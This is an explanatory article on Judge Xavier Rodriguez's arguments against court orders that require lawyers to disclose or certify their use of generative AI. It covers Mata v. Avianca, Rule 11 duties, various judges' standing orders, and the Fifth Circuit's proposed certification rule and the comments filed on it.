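# Judge Xavier Rodriguez on court rules and standing orders for AI-generated filings

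## Mata v. Avianca, the first standing orders and what Rule 11 already requires

Xavier Rodriguez, a United States district judge in San Antonio, in the Western District of Texas, has written and spoken since 2023 about generative AI in legal practice. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text or other content in response to a user's prompt. Some courts now require lawyers to disclose that they used it in a filing, or to certify that a person checked its output. Rodriguez thinks these requirements are likely unnecessary, given the duties lawyers already had, and can do harm.

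Rodriguez has a background in procedure and technology. He was a partner at the law firm Fulbright & Jaworski and spent about a year on the Supreme Court of Texas before President George W. Bush appointed him to the federal bench in 2003, according to *U.S. District Judge Xavier Rodriguez*, his biography on the website of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. He edits a handbook on electronic discovery, the exchange of emails and other digital records before trial, and chairs his court's IT committee. St. Mary's University School of Law's *The Hon. Xavier Rodriguez* lists his 2022 article on sanctions under the civil rules. MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* reported that he helped found a consortium of judges who share what they know about AI, with 325 members at last count, and that he was working on a generative AI tool for his court.

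### The case

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and they needed cases that supported this. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the Southern District of New York later described, almost day by day, how the lawyers found the cases they used.

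Steven Schwartz did the legal work, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers because Schwartz practised in state courts and was not admitted in that federal district. Their firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family and thought it was a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, then to provide case law, then to "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions, with convincing names and citations, and Schwartz quoted them in the brief without having the full text of any of them. LoDuca read the brief for style but did not look up the cases. He filed it on March 1, 2023, with a declaration under penalty of perjury that its contents were true.

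Accounts of the case differ on how many decisions were fake because several counts appear in the opinion. In its reply brief, Avianca named seven decisions that its lawyers could not find. The court then ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. The lawyers eventually acknowledged that ChatGPT had generated six. A seventh, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, also did not exist as cited, though the Supreme Court did decide a case of that name. Each was a fabricated citation, meaning a reference in a filing to a case or quotation that does not exist, which is often called a hallucination when generative AI is the cause.

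The lawyers' later conduct mattered more to the outcome than the brief itself. LoDuca forwarded Avianca's reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but withdrew nothing. When the court demanded the cases, LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on vacation when Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts of the supposed decisions attached. One of the decisions cited itself as precedent. Another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a wrongful-death claim over one man and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight to New York.

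On May 4 the judge issued a show-cause order, which tells a lawyer or party to explain why they should not be sanctioned. Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT, but wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his research. At the hearing on June 8 he conceded that he had done essentially no other research.

Castel ruled on June 22, 2023, that a fake opinion is not existing law, so a lawyer who relies on one violates Rule 11, the federal civil rule on what a person vouches for by filing a paper. He also found separately that each lawyer had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing, had sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and not disclosed that. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" alone would only have been unreasonable, and that the record would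 have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April.

The judge imposed a modest sanction, ordering the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 into the court's registry. They also had to send the opinion to their client and to each judge whom the fake decisions named as author. The judge ordered no further training, since the firm had already arranged some, and no apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". He saw "nothing inherently improper" in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool for help, so long as the lawyer makes sure that filings are accurate, as the rules already required.

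### Judge Starr's certificate

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, acted before that ruling. On May 30, 2023, five days after Schwartz's admission, he posted a standing order, which is one judge's order covering all cases, or all cases of a certain kind, before that judge. *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, reprinted it the same day. The order required every attorney to file a certificate attesting either that generative AI had drafted no part of the filing or that a human being had checked any AI-drafted language for accuracy "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". Starr soon extended the duty to people without lawyers and let filers certify once, at the start of a case, for everything they would file in it.

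His first reason was hallucination. He wrote that the programs "make stuff up—even quotes and citations". His second was what he called reliability or bias. He argued that attorneys swear an oath to set their prejudices aside, uphold the law and represent their clients, but the people who program these systems do not, so the systems owe no allegiance to any client or to the law. He accepted AI for some legal work, such as form divorces and anticipating questions at oral argument, but not for briefing. Anyone who thought a platform was accurate enough for briefing could ask permission and explain why.

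The certificate fits the first reason much better than the second, because looking up a citation in a law library will expose an invented case but not a slanted argument.

Starr would strike a filing, removing it from the record, if the attorney had not certified that they had read his requirements and understood that Rule 11 made them responsible for whatever they signed, regardless of who or what had drafted it. A missing certificate was therefore enough to lose a brief, even if every citation in it was sound. The form, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, uses "or" to join the statement that AI was not used and the statement that a person checked what it produced, so a lawyer could sign it without revealing whether AI had played any part. Starr thus imposed a certification requirement, which is a duty to state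 formally that one or the other was true, but hardly a disclosure requirement, which is a duty to tell the court that AI was used and sometimes which tool.

Texas lawyers mostly liked the order. Casady (2023), in *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise*, quoted the Dallas appellate lawyer Chad Ruback, who thought the certificate might make lawyers who were cutting corners stop and think. That is probably the best practical argument for requiring one, because it concerns lawyers' habits rather than the law. David Coale, another Dallas lawyer, thought Rule 11 already covered what had happened in New York, but he wanted the rule to mention AI expressly and the standard to be national, "not just this judge here and that judge there".

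Other judges borrowed Starr's text. Yeary (2026) quotes nearly the same certificate from Judge Olvera's rules in the Southern District of Texas, and Starr's hallucination passage from Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk's requirements in the Northern District. Starr's own court later adopted a local rule, which applies in all of the court's cases. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), in effect since September 3, 2024, a party that prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page. A party that omits the disclosure certifies that AI prepared no part of the brief. The rule is a true disclosure requirement and does not mention checking the AI's output.

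### How the orders varied

Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 such orders by February 2024, from about 2% of the country's more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges. More than a third dated from May to July 2023, right after the news of *Mata*. Some were one line long and others several pages, and their requirements were quite different.

The least demanding orders were reminders of existing rules. In December 2023, Judge Iain Johnston of the Northern District of Illinois told anyone using AI to comply with Rule 11(b) and with Rule 26(g), its counterpart for discovery papers. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) contrasted this with orders that also require disclosure or certification. Also in December 2023, Judge Fred Biery, who sits in the same court as Rodriguez, reminded counsel in a single case that by signing a pleading they vouch for its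 accuracy "regardless of drafting methodology employed".

Most orders combined disclosure with certification. In the Western District of Oklahoma, Palk's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* requires any party who uses generative AI to prepare a document to name the specific tool in that document and certify that a person has checked the AI-drafted portions, including all citations. Parties who fail to do so may face sanctions. The duty covers both lawyers and pro se litigants (people who appear in court without a lawyer).

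A few judges banned the use of AI in filings. In July 2023, Michael Newman of the Southern District of Ohio ordered that no attorney or pro se litigant may use AI to prepare any filing, with penalties up to dismissal of the lawsuit. He exempted legal search engines such as Westlaw and ordinary ones such as Google, but the exemption works less well now that both kinds have generative AI built in. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University's law school told Law360 that bans take a valuable resource from people who cannot afford a lawyer and do not qualify for legal aid. The Eastern District of Missouri aimed its ban specifically at pro se litigants.

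Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the Northern District of California wants lead trial counsel to verify AI-generated content personally, and makes counsel keep a record of every prompt in case it becomes relevant. Maura Grossman, who teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, objected that the lead lawyer in a large case is rarely the person who checks citations. She also expected lawyers to see saving prompts as an intrusion on their work product (preparatory material that the law generally shields from opponents) and to stop using the tools instead.

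Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, also of the Northern District of California, told Law360 that lawyers facing sanctions kept saying they hadn't known AI could produce false output, and he saw his order as a way to educate them. Judge Gene Pratter in Pennsylvania wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". Kang's point has some force, because Schwartz had said the same, but a judge can educate lawyers as well with a reminder as with a certificate.

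Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago, who had required filers to name their AI tool, withdrew his order after almost a year, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. A later tally, Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, has 479 entries that suggest caution, 190 that require disclosure or verification and 5 that prohibit AI. These figures don't show growth from the earlier count of 23, because the later tally includes court decisions as well as orders and rules.

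### What Rule 11 already requires

Rule 11 requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. Litigants without a lawyer must sign for themselves. The court must strike an unsigned paper if the filer does not promptly supply the missing signature.

Under Rule 11(b), whose text appears in the U.S. Code (2022), a person who presents a paper to the court thereby certifies that:

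1. it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
2. its legal contentions rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law;
3. its factual contentions have evidentiary support, or will likely have it after further investigation;
4. its denials of fact are warranted on the evidence, or reasonably based on belief or a lack of information.

Fabricated citations fall under the second item. A lawyer certifies a paper by filing it, so the rule requires no separate certificate. The certification continues after filing because the rule covers "later advocating" a paper as well as signing it. Castel read this to mean that a lawyer who leaves a false statement uncorrected in a pending motion is still advocating it.

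The signer certifies a filing to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but does not guarantee that everything in it is right. When the rulemakers introduced the inquiry requirement in 1983, their advisory committee wrote in a note that it was stricter than the old good-faith test, but that courts should not judge with hindsight. Courts should consider how much time the signer had, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the view of the law was plausible, and whether the signer depended on another member of the bar. The standard is the same for pro se litigants, although a court may take their situation into account. It is hard to think of circumstances in which looking up a case by its citation would be too much to ask. LoDuca was sanctioned even though he had depended on another member of the bar, a colleague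 of more than twenty-five years.

A court can impose Rule 11 sanctions on an opponent's motion or on its own initiative. The opponent must first serve the motion on the filer and wait 21 days, and may not file it if the filer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time. This protection, known as the safe harbor, does not apply when the court acts on its own initiative by issuing a show-cause order, as happened to LoDuca and Schwartz. So the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, requires a finding of subjective bad faith when the court starts the process, whereas on an opponent's motion it is enough that the lawyer's statement was objectively unreasonable. The bad-faith requirement comes from case law, not from the text of the rule. Under either procedure, a lawyer who was merely careless and owns up quickly may well escape a Rule 11 sanction.

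A sanction must be no harsher than needed to deter the lawyer, or others in a similar position, from the same conduct. It can be a penalty paid to the court or a nonmonetary sanction, such as a reprimand or a required course. The court can order payment of the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent moved for sanctions. It cannot fine a represented client for the lawyer's bad legal arguments. Except in exceptional circumstances, it must hold the law firm responsible along with the lawyer.

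Starr's certificate added to these existing requirements an advance warning, a prescribed way to check, and a penalty that required no finding about anyone's state of mind, but it created no new responsibility for the truth of a filing.

### The rules of professional conduct

Lawyers must also follow the ethics rules of the state that licenses them. Most states base these rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), three of which apply to AI-drafted filings.

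Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. The ABA's commentary adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

Rule 3.3, on candor to the court, bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law or leaving a material one uncorrected. Castel cited New York's version against LoDuca and Schwartz. Because the rule requires knowledge, a lawyer who sincerely believes a fabricated case is real breaches it only by staying silent after learning the truth.

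Rule 5.3 requires lawyers who supervise nonlawyers to take reasonable steps to ensure their conduct is compatible with the lawyer's obligations. The ABA had paralegals and outside contractors in mind, so applying the rule to ChatGPT requires an analogy. The lawyer treats its output like an assistant's draft and reviews it before signing.

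## Rodriguez's argument against AI disclosure orders, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 the president of the State Bar of Texas asked Rodriguez to join a taskforce on AI. He found its pace slow and turned his own research notes into an article. He gave this account to Smith in *Responsibly Diving into Generative AI with Judge Xavier Rodriguez*, an undated interview on the website of Everlaw, which sells electronic discovery software. The interview came out after the article.

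The article, Rodriguez (2023), *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Practice of Law*, came out that autumn in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. It is a primer for lawyers, mostly about other matters such as client confidentiality, deepfaked evidence and how to bill for work that AI has sped up. Rodriguez argues against disclosure orders in two short passages, one on lawyers' duties and one on judges.

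### The duties lawyers already have

Rodriguez first advises lawyers never to file an AI-generated document without checking its facts, its citations, and whether its analysis is good advocacy. He then quotes Rule 11 and the ABA's Model Rule 3.3, on candor to the court. Because lawyers must already make a reasonable inquiry, he concludes that "it is likely unnecessary for judges to issue additional standing orders" that make them declare their use of AI and certify that they checked the filing.

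Rodriguez qualifies his claim with "likely", and he does not say that judges lack the power to issue such orders or that the orders cannot work. His reasoning shows that they add no new duty to get the law right, but not that they have no effect, since a judge may repeat an old duty because lawyers are neglecting it. To argue against the orders, and not merely call them superfluous, he also needs to show that they have drawbacks, which he does in the second passage and in the interview.

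Of the two rules he quotes, Rule 11 does nearly all the work, since Model Rule 3.3 covers only knowing falsehoods.

### What he left open

Right after his conclusion, Rodriguez lists questions he considers unsettled, including whether an AI platform counts as a nonlawyer whom the lawyer must supervise under Model Rule 5.3 and whether negligent reliance on AI violates the rules at all. He suggests that rules and ethics committees consider strengthening the language.

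Rodriguez's doubt about whether negligence violates the existing rules is a problem for his argument, because those rules may then not cover a lawyer who trusted the tool and didn't check its output. The doubt seems overstated for Rule 11, which requires a reasonable inquiry, though courts that start the sanctions process themselves may also require bad faith. For the ethics rules, the gap is real. Still, his remedy is consistent with the rest of his position, since he would have a committee amend the rule for everyone rather than have each judge address the problem for one courtroom.

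The argument is weaker under Texas law. Rodriguez published a state version, *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Law in Texas*, in the South Texas Law Review in fall 2023, and the San Antonio Bar Association's *San Antonio Lawyer* reprinted the part on lawyers' duties in its July/August 2024 issue. The article cites Texas Rule 13 instead of federal Rule 11 and reaches the same conclusion in the same words. But under Rule 13 the signer certifies only that a filing is not "groundless and brought in bad faith", or groundless and brought to harass. A lawyer who carelessly files a fabricated citation, without a bad motive, may not have broken that rule.

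Rodriguez writes that Rule 13 arguably reaches pro se litigants only if they knew beforehand that the pleading was groundless and false, and that the state's rules advisory committee may wish to consider changing it. His taskforce went further in its *2023-24 Year-End Report* (2024), which asked the rules committees to consider new language for both lawyers and pro se litigants on verifying all filings and avoiding AI "misinformation or hallucinations". The report gives its recommendations as the taskforce's consensus, so Rodriguez was apparently willing to see AI named in a rule. In July, the Supreme Court of Texas (2024) referred the idea to its advisory committee, which was still reviewing possible amendments the following March (Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee, 2025).

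### The practical objections

In his article's passage on judges, Rodriguez calls the duty to disclose any AI use "very problematic considering how ubiquitous AI tools have become". He gave fuller reasons in a friendly interview with Everlaw, which was adding generative AI to its products and had donated software to a class he teaches. The interviewer, Smith, is an Everlaw marketing manager and did not raise the judges' counterarguments. But Rodriguez had already made his main points in the article, so the interview is very unlikely to have prompted them.

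His first complaint was that many orders are "kind of inarticulate", because they refer to AI without saying which kind. In the article he guessed that the judges had meant generative AI. The complaint is fair against some orders and not others. Starr's certificate was expressly about generative AI. A week later, Judge Michael Baylson of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania required filers to disclose whether AI "has been used in any way", according to the text in Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*

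A broad order of that kind covers tools that lawyers use every day. Rodriguez named Westlaw and Lexis, the two big legal research services, and Grammarly, which corrects prose. He asked whether judges want a notice every time someone uses Westlaw Precision. Limiting the order to generative AI would help less than it seems, because Westlaw and Lexis were already adding generative features when he wrote the article, so a lawyer would have to know which feature had produced each result.

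Rodriguez thought court bans on AI were "even worse" than disclosure orders. He was less critical of law firms that forbid AI, since they want to know where their data goes and who can see their prompts, but he expected them to end up at a competitive disadvantage.

Rodriguez also objected to one judge's requirement that lawyers save their prompts, which he called "putting the cart before the horse". Law360 found two judges who advised this, Martínez-Olguín and Kang. Rodriguez did not elaborate, but presumably he meant that nobody needs the prompts until something has gone wrong with a filing. By then a lawyer may have deleted them. In *Mata* the prompts helped show how the fake cases got into the brief, so the requirement has some use. But it mostly burdens careful lawyers, who must keep a record of their drafting that no court will need.

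Finally, he said the orders discourage lawyers from practicing and experimenting with the tools. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. At his taskforce's request, the state bar surveyed 20,000 Texas lawyers, and 651 responded. The taskforce reported that those who did not use AI mainly cited cybersecurity, ethical concerns and not knowing how to use it. Court orders were not among the main reasons, though they may have prompted some of the ethical concerns. Few judges had issued orders by then, so the survey can't show what would happen if most did.

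### A reminder that does not mention AI

When colleagues asked, Rodriguez advised against disclosure orders. He told Smith that if courts did anything, they should declare that all litigants, with or without lawyers, are responsible for the accuracy of their filings, "and leave it tech agnostic". Such a technology-neutral reminder needs no definition of AI and no extra paperwork, and it will not go out of date when the software changes. Judge Biery's reminder to counsel comes close to this.

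The reminder's one real weakness is that if it never mentions AI, lawyers cannot learn from it that AI invents cases, which limits its use for Judge Kang's aim of educating them. Lawyers already believe that their filings should be accurate, and they think the chatbot's answer is accurate. Even Rodriguez's recommended wording, in the Texas version of his article, has a note citing a local rule of the Eastern District of Texas that specifically warns pro se litigants about AI tools.

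Kang gave Law360 a second reason: he hoped that a public order would promote trust in the courts by showing litigants that judges knew about the issue and would hold parties to basic standards. A public reminder could do this too, if it mentioned AI. Kang's order also tells filers who use AI to comply with protective orders and their duties on privilege, which Rodriguez's wording leaves out. A brief can be accurate even if its author pasted a client's secrets into a chatbot. Existing rules forbid that as well, but a reminder about accuracy does not remind filers of those rules.

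Judge Pratter defended her AI order in terms of lawyers' personal commitment. She compared it to another of her orders, which requires pro se litigants to disclose help from a lawyer who has not appeared in the case. A Rule 11 signature already commits the lawyer personally, but lawyers sign papers all the time, and the signature does not refer to any particular step. A lawyer who has to write "I checked every citation" may well notice if it isn't true.

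Rodriguez thought lawyers were learning anyway. He said it had taken "at least a dozen mistakes" before the message seemed to get across. Grossman likewise expected fake citations to go away as lawyers came to understand the tools.

### One brief under three sets of rules

Suppose a lawyer is opposing a motion to dismiss a claim for unpaid wages. She finds and reads four cases using a research service that ranks results with AI. She asks a chatbot to draft two paragraphs on a side issue, and the draft cites a fifth case, which does not exist. She runs the brief through a grammar checker that rewrites some of her sentences. Then she signs and files it without looking up the fifth case.

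The broad disclosure order in the table is modelled on the disclosure half of Baylson's order, and the certification is modelled on Starr's.

| Rule in force | What she must tell the court | Must she look up the fifth case? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad disclosure order | That she used AI, which would be true of any one of the three tools | No |
| Generative AI certification | That a person checks whatever generative AI drafts: the chatbot's paragraphs and perhaps the grammar checker's rewriting | Yes |
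| Rule 11 alone | Nothing beyond her signature | Yes |

None of the three catches the fake case unless somebody looks it up. The disclosure order might lead the judge or the opponent to do so, but the disclosure is a weak signal because she would have to make the same one if she had used only the grammar checker. Nearly everyone else would have to make it too, so the brief with the invented case would carry the same notice as the others. This illustrates Rodriguez's point about ubiquitous tools.

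The other half of Baylson's order is better because the duty it imposes is technology-neutral, except that it applies only to filers who have used AI. They must certify that "each and every citation" has been verified as accurate, whichever tool it came from.

A generative AI certification and Rule 11 both require the lookup that the lawyer skipped, so Rodriguez is right that the certification adds no new duty to check. But it does name the step, which might have prompted her to take it. If she had certified when filing that she had checked the chatbot's cases, she would have made a statement she knew to be false, and Model Rule 3.3 would clearly apply. Under Rule 11 alone, she could say that she was careless and believed the case was real. A certification attached to each brief would therefore partly close the gap on negligence that Rodriguez pointed out. Starr's version does this less well,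 because lawyers could sign it once at the start of a case, as a promise about future filings.

If the fifth case came instead from a colleague's old brief, and the lawyer did not know that a chatbot had written that passage, she would honestly think the certification did not apply to it. Rule 11 would still require her to look up the case, and a technology-neutral reminder would still apply.

### Grossman, Grimm and Brown

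Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown reached much the same view as Rodriguez in the same months. Grossman and Brown are professors of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Grossman is also a lawyer. Grimm is a retired federal judge who directed a judicial institute at Duke University's law school. Their agreement with Rodriguez is not independent support, since he thanked Grossman for her help with his article and cited the one she wrote with Grimm and Brown.

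Grossman and colleagues are firmer than Rodriguez about existing law. They say that anyone who relies on cases from a chatbot without confirming them has "clearly" failed to make a reasonable inquiry. They also cite Rule 26(g), which covers discovery papers, and the ethical duties of competence and confidentiality. A judge can also refer a lawyer to the state bar, which can take away the lawyer's licence. They write that if Rule 11 does not deter lawyers, it is hard to imagine what one judge's order would add.

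That is a good answer to the problem of lawyers who knowingly take the risk, but it does little to address Kang's concern about lawyers who are unaware of it. The paper replies that any competent lawyer should know about the risk after two well-publicised cases.

Their account of how chatbots go wrong also shows that checking a citation has to include reading the case. A language model produces likely words and has no separate means of telling fact from fiction. When they asked ChatGPT for a Tennessee case about a noisy dog, it cited *Benge v. Williams*, a real case, but one about medical malpractice in Texas. When they asked for a newspaper article about the decision, ChatGPT described a quarrel between neighbours over barking. A lawyer who only confirmed that *Benge* was in a database would have missed the mistake.

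Their main complaint about the orders is inconsistency. Within ten days in 2023, Starr, Baylson, Fuentes and Judge Stephen Vaden of the U.S. Court of International Trade imposed four different duties. Fuentes required filers to disclose which AI tool they had used and how. Vaden required them to identify the program and the passages it had drafted, and to certify that they had not exposed confidential business information.

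Grimm told Law360 that the chance of making a mistake becomes "huge" when every judge has their own order. Some districts already had two or three such orders.

The paper recommends that a court that wants to act publish a draft local rule and take comments before adopting it. When a judge "shoots out an order", Grimm said in EDRM's *Should Courts Use Standing Orders or Local Rules to Address A.I.?*, nobody gets the chance to ask whether it is needed. A local rule would make judges in one district consistent with each other, but other districts could still differ. A rule about generative AI would also have to define the term, which has caused much of the trouble with existing orders.

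They do not object to a standing order that only warns litigants about generative AI. This departs slightly from Rodriguez's advice and is probably an improvement, because such a warning gives lawyers the information Kang wanted them to have without requiring anyone to file anything.

### People without lawyers

Rodriguez expects pro se litigants to write their complaints and briefs with ChatGPT or a similar tool, and he does not want to stop them. He told Smith that the result might be better than "the scribble that we get sometimes" and might make their claims easier to understand.

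He also worries that AI will give them too much confidence in weak cases, and that courts will receive more filings and more false citations than they can handle. His article cites an Oregon prisoner who had missed the deadline for challenging his imprisonment and argued that ChatGPT had since helped him discover new arguments. The prisoner did not understand that his claim was still too late. The court turned him down because it was late, not because ChatGPT had made an error, so a certificate about citations would not have helped him.

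Checking is the harder problem, because pro se litigants need to verify what a chatbot tells them and many have no good way to do it. Rodriguez called this "a circular world". He suggested that clerks' offices offer more resources for looking up cases, and that courts consider using their own chatbots to explain procedure. Grossman and colleagues expected the gap between lawyers and pro se litigants to widen for a time, as lawyers moved to systems built for legal research and pro se litigants relied on free ones.

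Rodriguez's reminder helps these litigants least, because telling them they are responsible for accuracy does not give them a database for checking it. A certification rule like Starr's is worse for them, since it requires the same check and lets the court strike a filing that lacks the certificate.

Grossman and her co-authors would have courts post a notice on their websites explaining the duty to verify and the possible sanctions. They also see no problem with requiring pro se litigants to disclose any drafting assistance. If a chatbot counts as assistance, this is the kind of disclosure requirement they oppose for lawyers, and it is close to Pratter's comparison.

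Daniel Linna more practically suggested that judges check pro se litigants' citations themselves, using the research tools that courts already have. This takes staff time, and Rodriguez said courts had little money to subscribe to existing software that spots nonexistent cases.

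## The Fifth Circuit's proposed certification rule and his comment on it, 2023 to 2024

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit hears appeals from the federal courts of Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, including Rodriguez's. On November 21, 2023, it posted a draft rule on generative AI and invited comments until January 4, 2024. Adopting the rule would have made it the first federal appeals court to have one, according to *Lawyers Criticize Fifth Circuit AI Rule as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). Rodriguez responded a week later with his own certification rule.

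### What filers would have certified

Filers in the Fifth Circuit already submitted a certificate of compliance, which covers matters such as word count and typeface. The Fifth Circuit's *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* proposed adding a statement about AI use. Lawyers and pro se litigants would have certified either that they had used no generative AI program in drafting the document, or that all AI-generated text, including citations and legal analysis, had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". If they made a material misrepresentation, the court could strike the document and sanction the person who signed it.

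The proposed rule's wording is close to Judge Starr's, but its form required disclosure as well as certification. Starr's filers signed one statement that covered documents drafted with or without generative AI. The Fifth Circuit's form had a separate box for each, so filers would have to reveal whether they had used it. They would also certify each document separately, vouching for checks already done, whereas Starr let them promise at the start of a case to do the checks later.

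### The comment from Rodriguez and Grossman

Rodriguez emailed a very short comment to the clerk's office on November 28, 2023, on behalf of himself and Maura Grossman. The Fifth Circuit (2024) published it as the third of 17 comments. Rodriguez and Grossman "respectfully suggest the following to be technology neutral in tone", cite the article that Grossman wrote with Grimm and Brown, and propose new text. Their version would require filers to certify that "all citations and legal analysis has been reviewed for accuracy". It keeps the court's wording on the penalty for misrepresentation.

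They removed every reference to AI, so filers would not have to disclose whether they had used it. But they kept the certification and broadened it. The court's draft required a check only of AI-generated text, while theirs covers every citation in every document. The only reason they gave was technology neutrality. They did not write that the rule was unnecessary, that other rules already covered the problem, or that lawyers would stop using AI.

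Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reported that a Texas federal judge had joined the opposition to the proposal. The judge must be Rodriguez, the only judge among the commenters, but the article overstates what he wrote. He opposed the wording and offered a replacement.

Rodriguez's comment changes his position in one respect. In his article, he had thought certificates for AI-assisted filings were likely unnecessary, given lawyers' existing duties. The certificate he proposed in the comment, that lawyers have checked everything, is just as redundant. It also goes further than the reminder he recommended in the Everlaw interview, which nobody would have to sign. Perhaps he thought one more line in a certificate filers were already signing would add little work, or that the court was going to adopt some rule, having published a draft. He gave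 neither reason. Since he proposed this text, though, redundancy cannot have been his main objection to the court's draft.

### How the redraft compares

The Institute for Justice's *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024) uses an example to show the advantage of the broader redraft. One lawyer writes a research memo using an AI feature in Westlaw, and a colleague copies part of it into a brief without knowing where the words came from. Under the court's draft, the colleague would make an honest mistake by ticking the box for no AI, and so would not certify that anything had been checked. Under the redraft, the colleague would have to check the passage like any other.

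Carolyn Elefant, a Maryland lawyer, supported neutrality by pointing out that people invented cases long before ChatGPT, an argument Rodriguez and Grossman left out. She quoted a 1972 Supreme Court opinion about a prisoner who, when he ran short of real authorities, cited *Aesop v. Fables* and *Dogood v. The Planet Earth* and wrote an eloquent decision for each. Other prisoners then began citing them. Elefant opposed the proposal, but wrote that if the court found Rule 11 inadequate, it should make all attorneys certify that a human had verified their citations, whatever tool they had used. Her alternative is nearly the same as the Rodriguez and Grossman rule, with one important difference.

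Several commenters had complained that requiring review by "a human" was too weak. Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, wanted the reviewer to be an attorney admitted to practice before the court or someone working under that attorney's direct supervision. Rodriguez and Grossman instead removed "a human" from their text and did not specify who must do the reviewing. A lawyer could therefore run the brief through citation-checking software and truthfully certify that it had been reviewed. Rodriguez and Grossman surely did not intend this. Thomas Wright, a Houston appellate lawyer who also preferred no rule, avoided the problem in his fallback wording.

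| Version | What the filer certifies was checked | Who must check it | Does the filer reveal AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's draft | Text generated by AI | A human | Yes |
| Institute for Justice's fallback | Text generated by AI | A human | No |
| Rodriguez and Grossman | All citations and legal analysis | Not specified | No |
| Wright's fallback | All text, whether a person or AI wrote it | A human | No |

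Wright's version seems the best of the four. Its requirements are as neutral as those in Rodriguez's, and because it mentions AI, it also serves as a warning.

### The case for a stricter rule

Only two commenters plainly approved of the proposal, and neither argued for it at any length. Peter Wechsler of Miami pointed to the briefs with bogus cases and attached some articles. Lance Stevens, a Mississippi lawyer, approved but feared that review "by a human" might become the standard of care, the level of diligence that the law expects of a competent lawyer. His letter appears in full in another copy of the Fifth Circuit's compilation.

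The best argument for regulating AI in briefs came from lawyers who thought the proposed rule was far too lenient. Peter Winders, general counsel of the Florida firm Carlton Fields, forwarded an email in which the firm's president, Gary Sasso, called the proposal "almost worse than no policy at all". Sasso wrote that it would let a lawyer have ChatGPT write the whole brief and then ask a first-year associate to check that the cases exist and that the brief describes them correctly. Nobody would have looked for cases supporting the other side, or for a better legal theory than the one ChatGPT produced. Judges rely on the parties' briefs when they write opinions that bind everyone in the circuit, so a poorly researched brief can do harm beyond the one case.

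This is also a good objection to the Rodriguez and Grossman text, because a review for accuracy will not find a case that the brief leaves out. Sasso's explanation that generative AI "cannot think" has dated, but his point about omissions does not depend on it. However, lawyers also miss cases without AI, and no certificate can show that research was thorough. Sasso's colleague Steven Dupre suggested that if the court allowed AI at all, the lead lawyer who signed the document should have to do the review. Grossman had already objected to a similar requirement in Judge Martínez-Olguín's order.

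### The case against any AI rule

About ten of the commenters opposed the rule outright. Many of their complaints concerned disclosure, and the redraft would have met those. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, noted that a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to draft a motion would tick the same box as one who has written the motion and asks ChatGPT to make a section clearer. The second lawyer might then give up a useful tool for fear of making the judges suspicious of the brief, or might be tempted to lie, since this kind of editing is practically impossible to detect. Andrew Gould, a Houston appellate lawyer who supported the court's aim, also worried about suspicion. He had begun experimenting with Westlaw's AI search and could not tell whether using it to find cases counted as using AI to draft.

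David Coale had wanted Rule 11 to mention AI expressly when Starr issued his order in 2023. He now thought a special rule would add little and would cause satellite litigation, or side disputes about compliance instead of the merits. He described a Tennessee case in which one side accused the other of abusing the double-spacing setting, until the judge told them to find something else to do. Whether a lawyer "used" generative AI is much harder to establish than line spacing, which anyone can measure with a ruler. An opponent who might get a brief struck has a strong incentive to try to prove it, perhaps with a report from unreliable AI-detection software.

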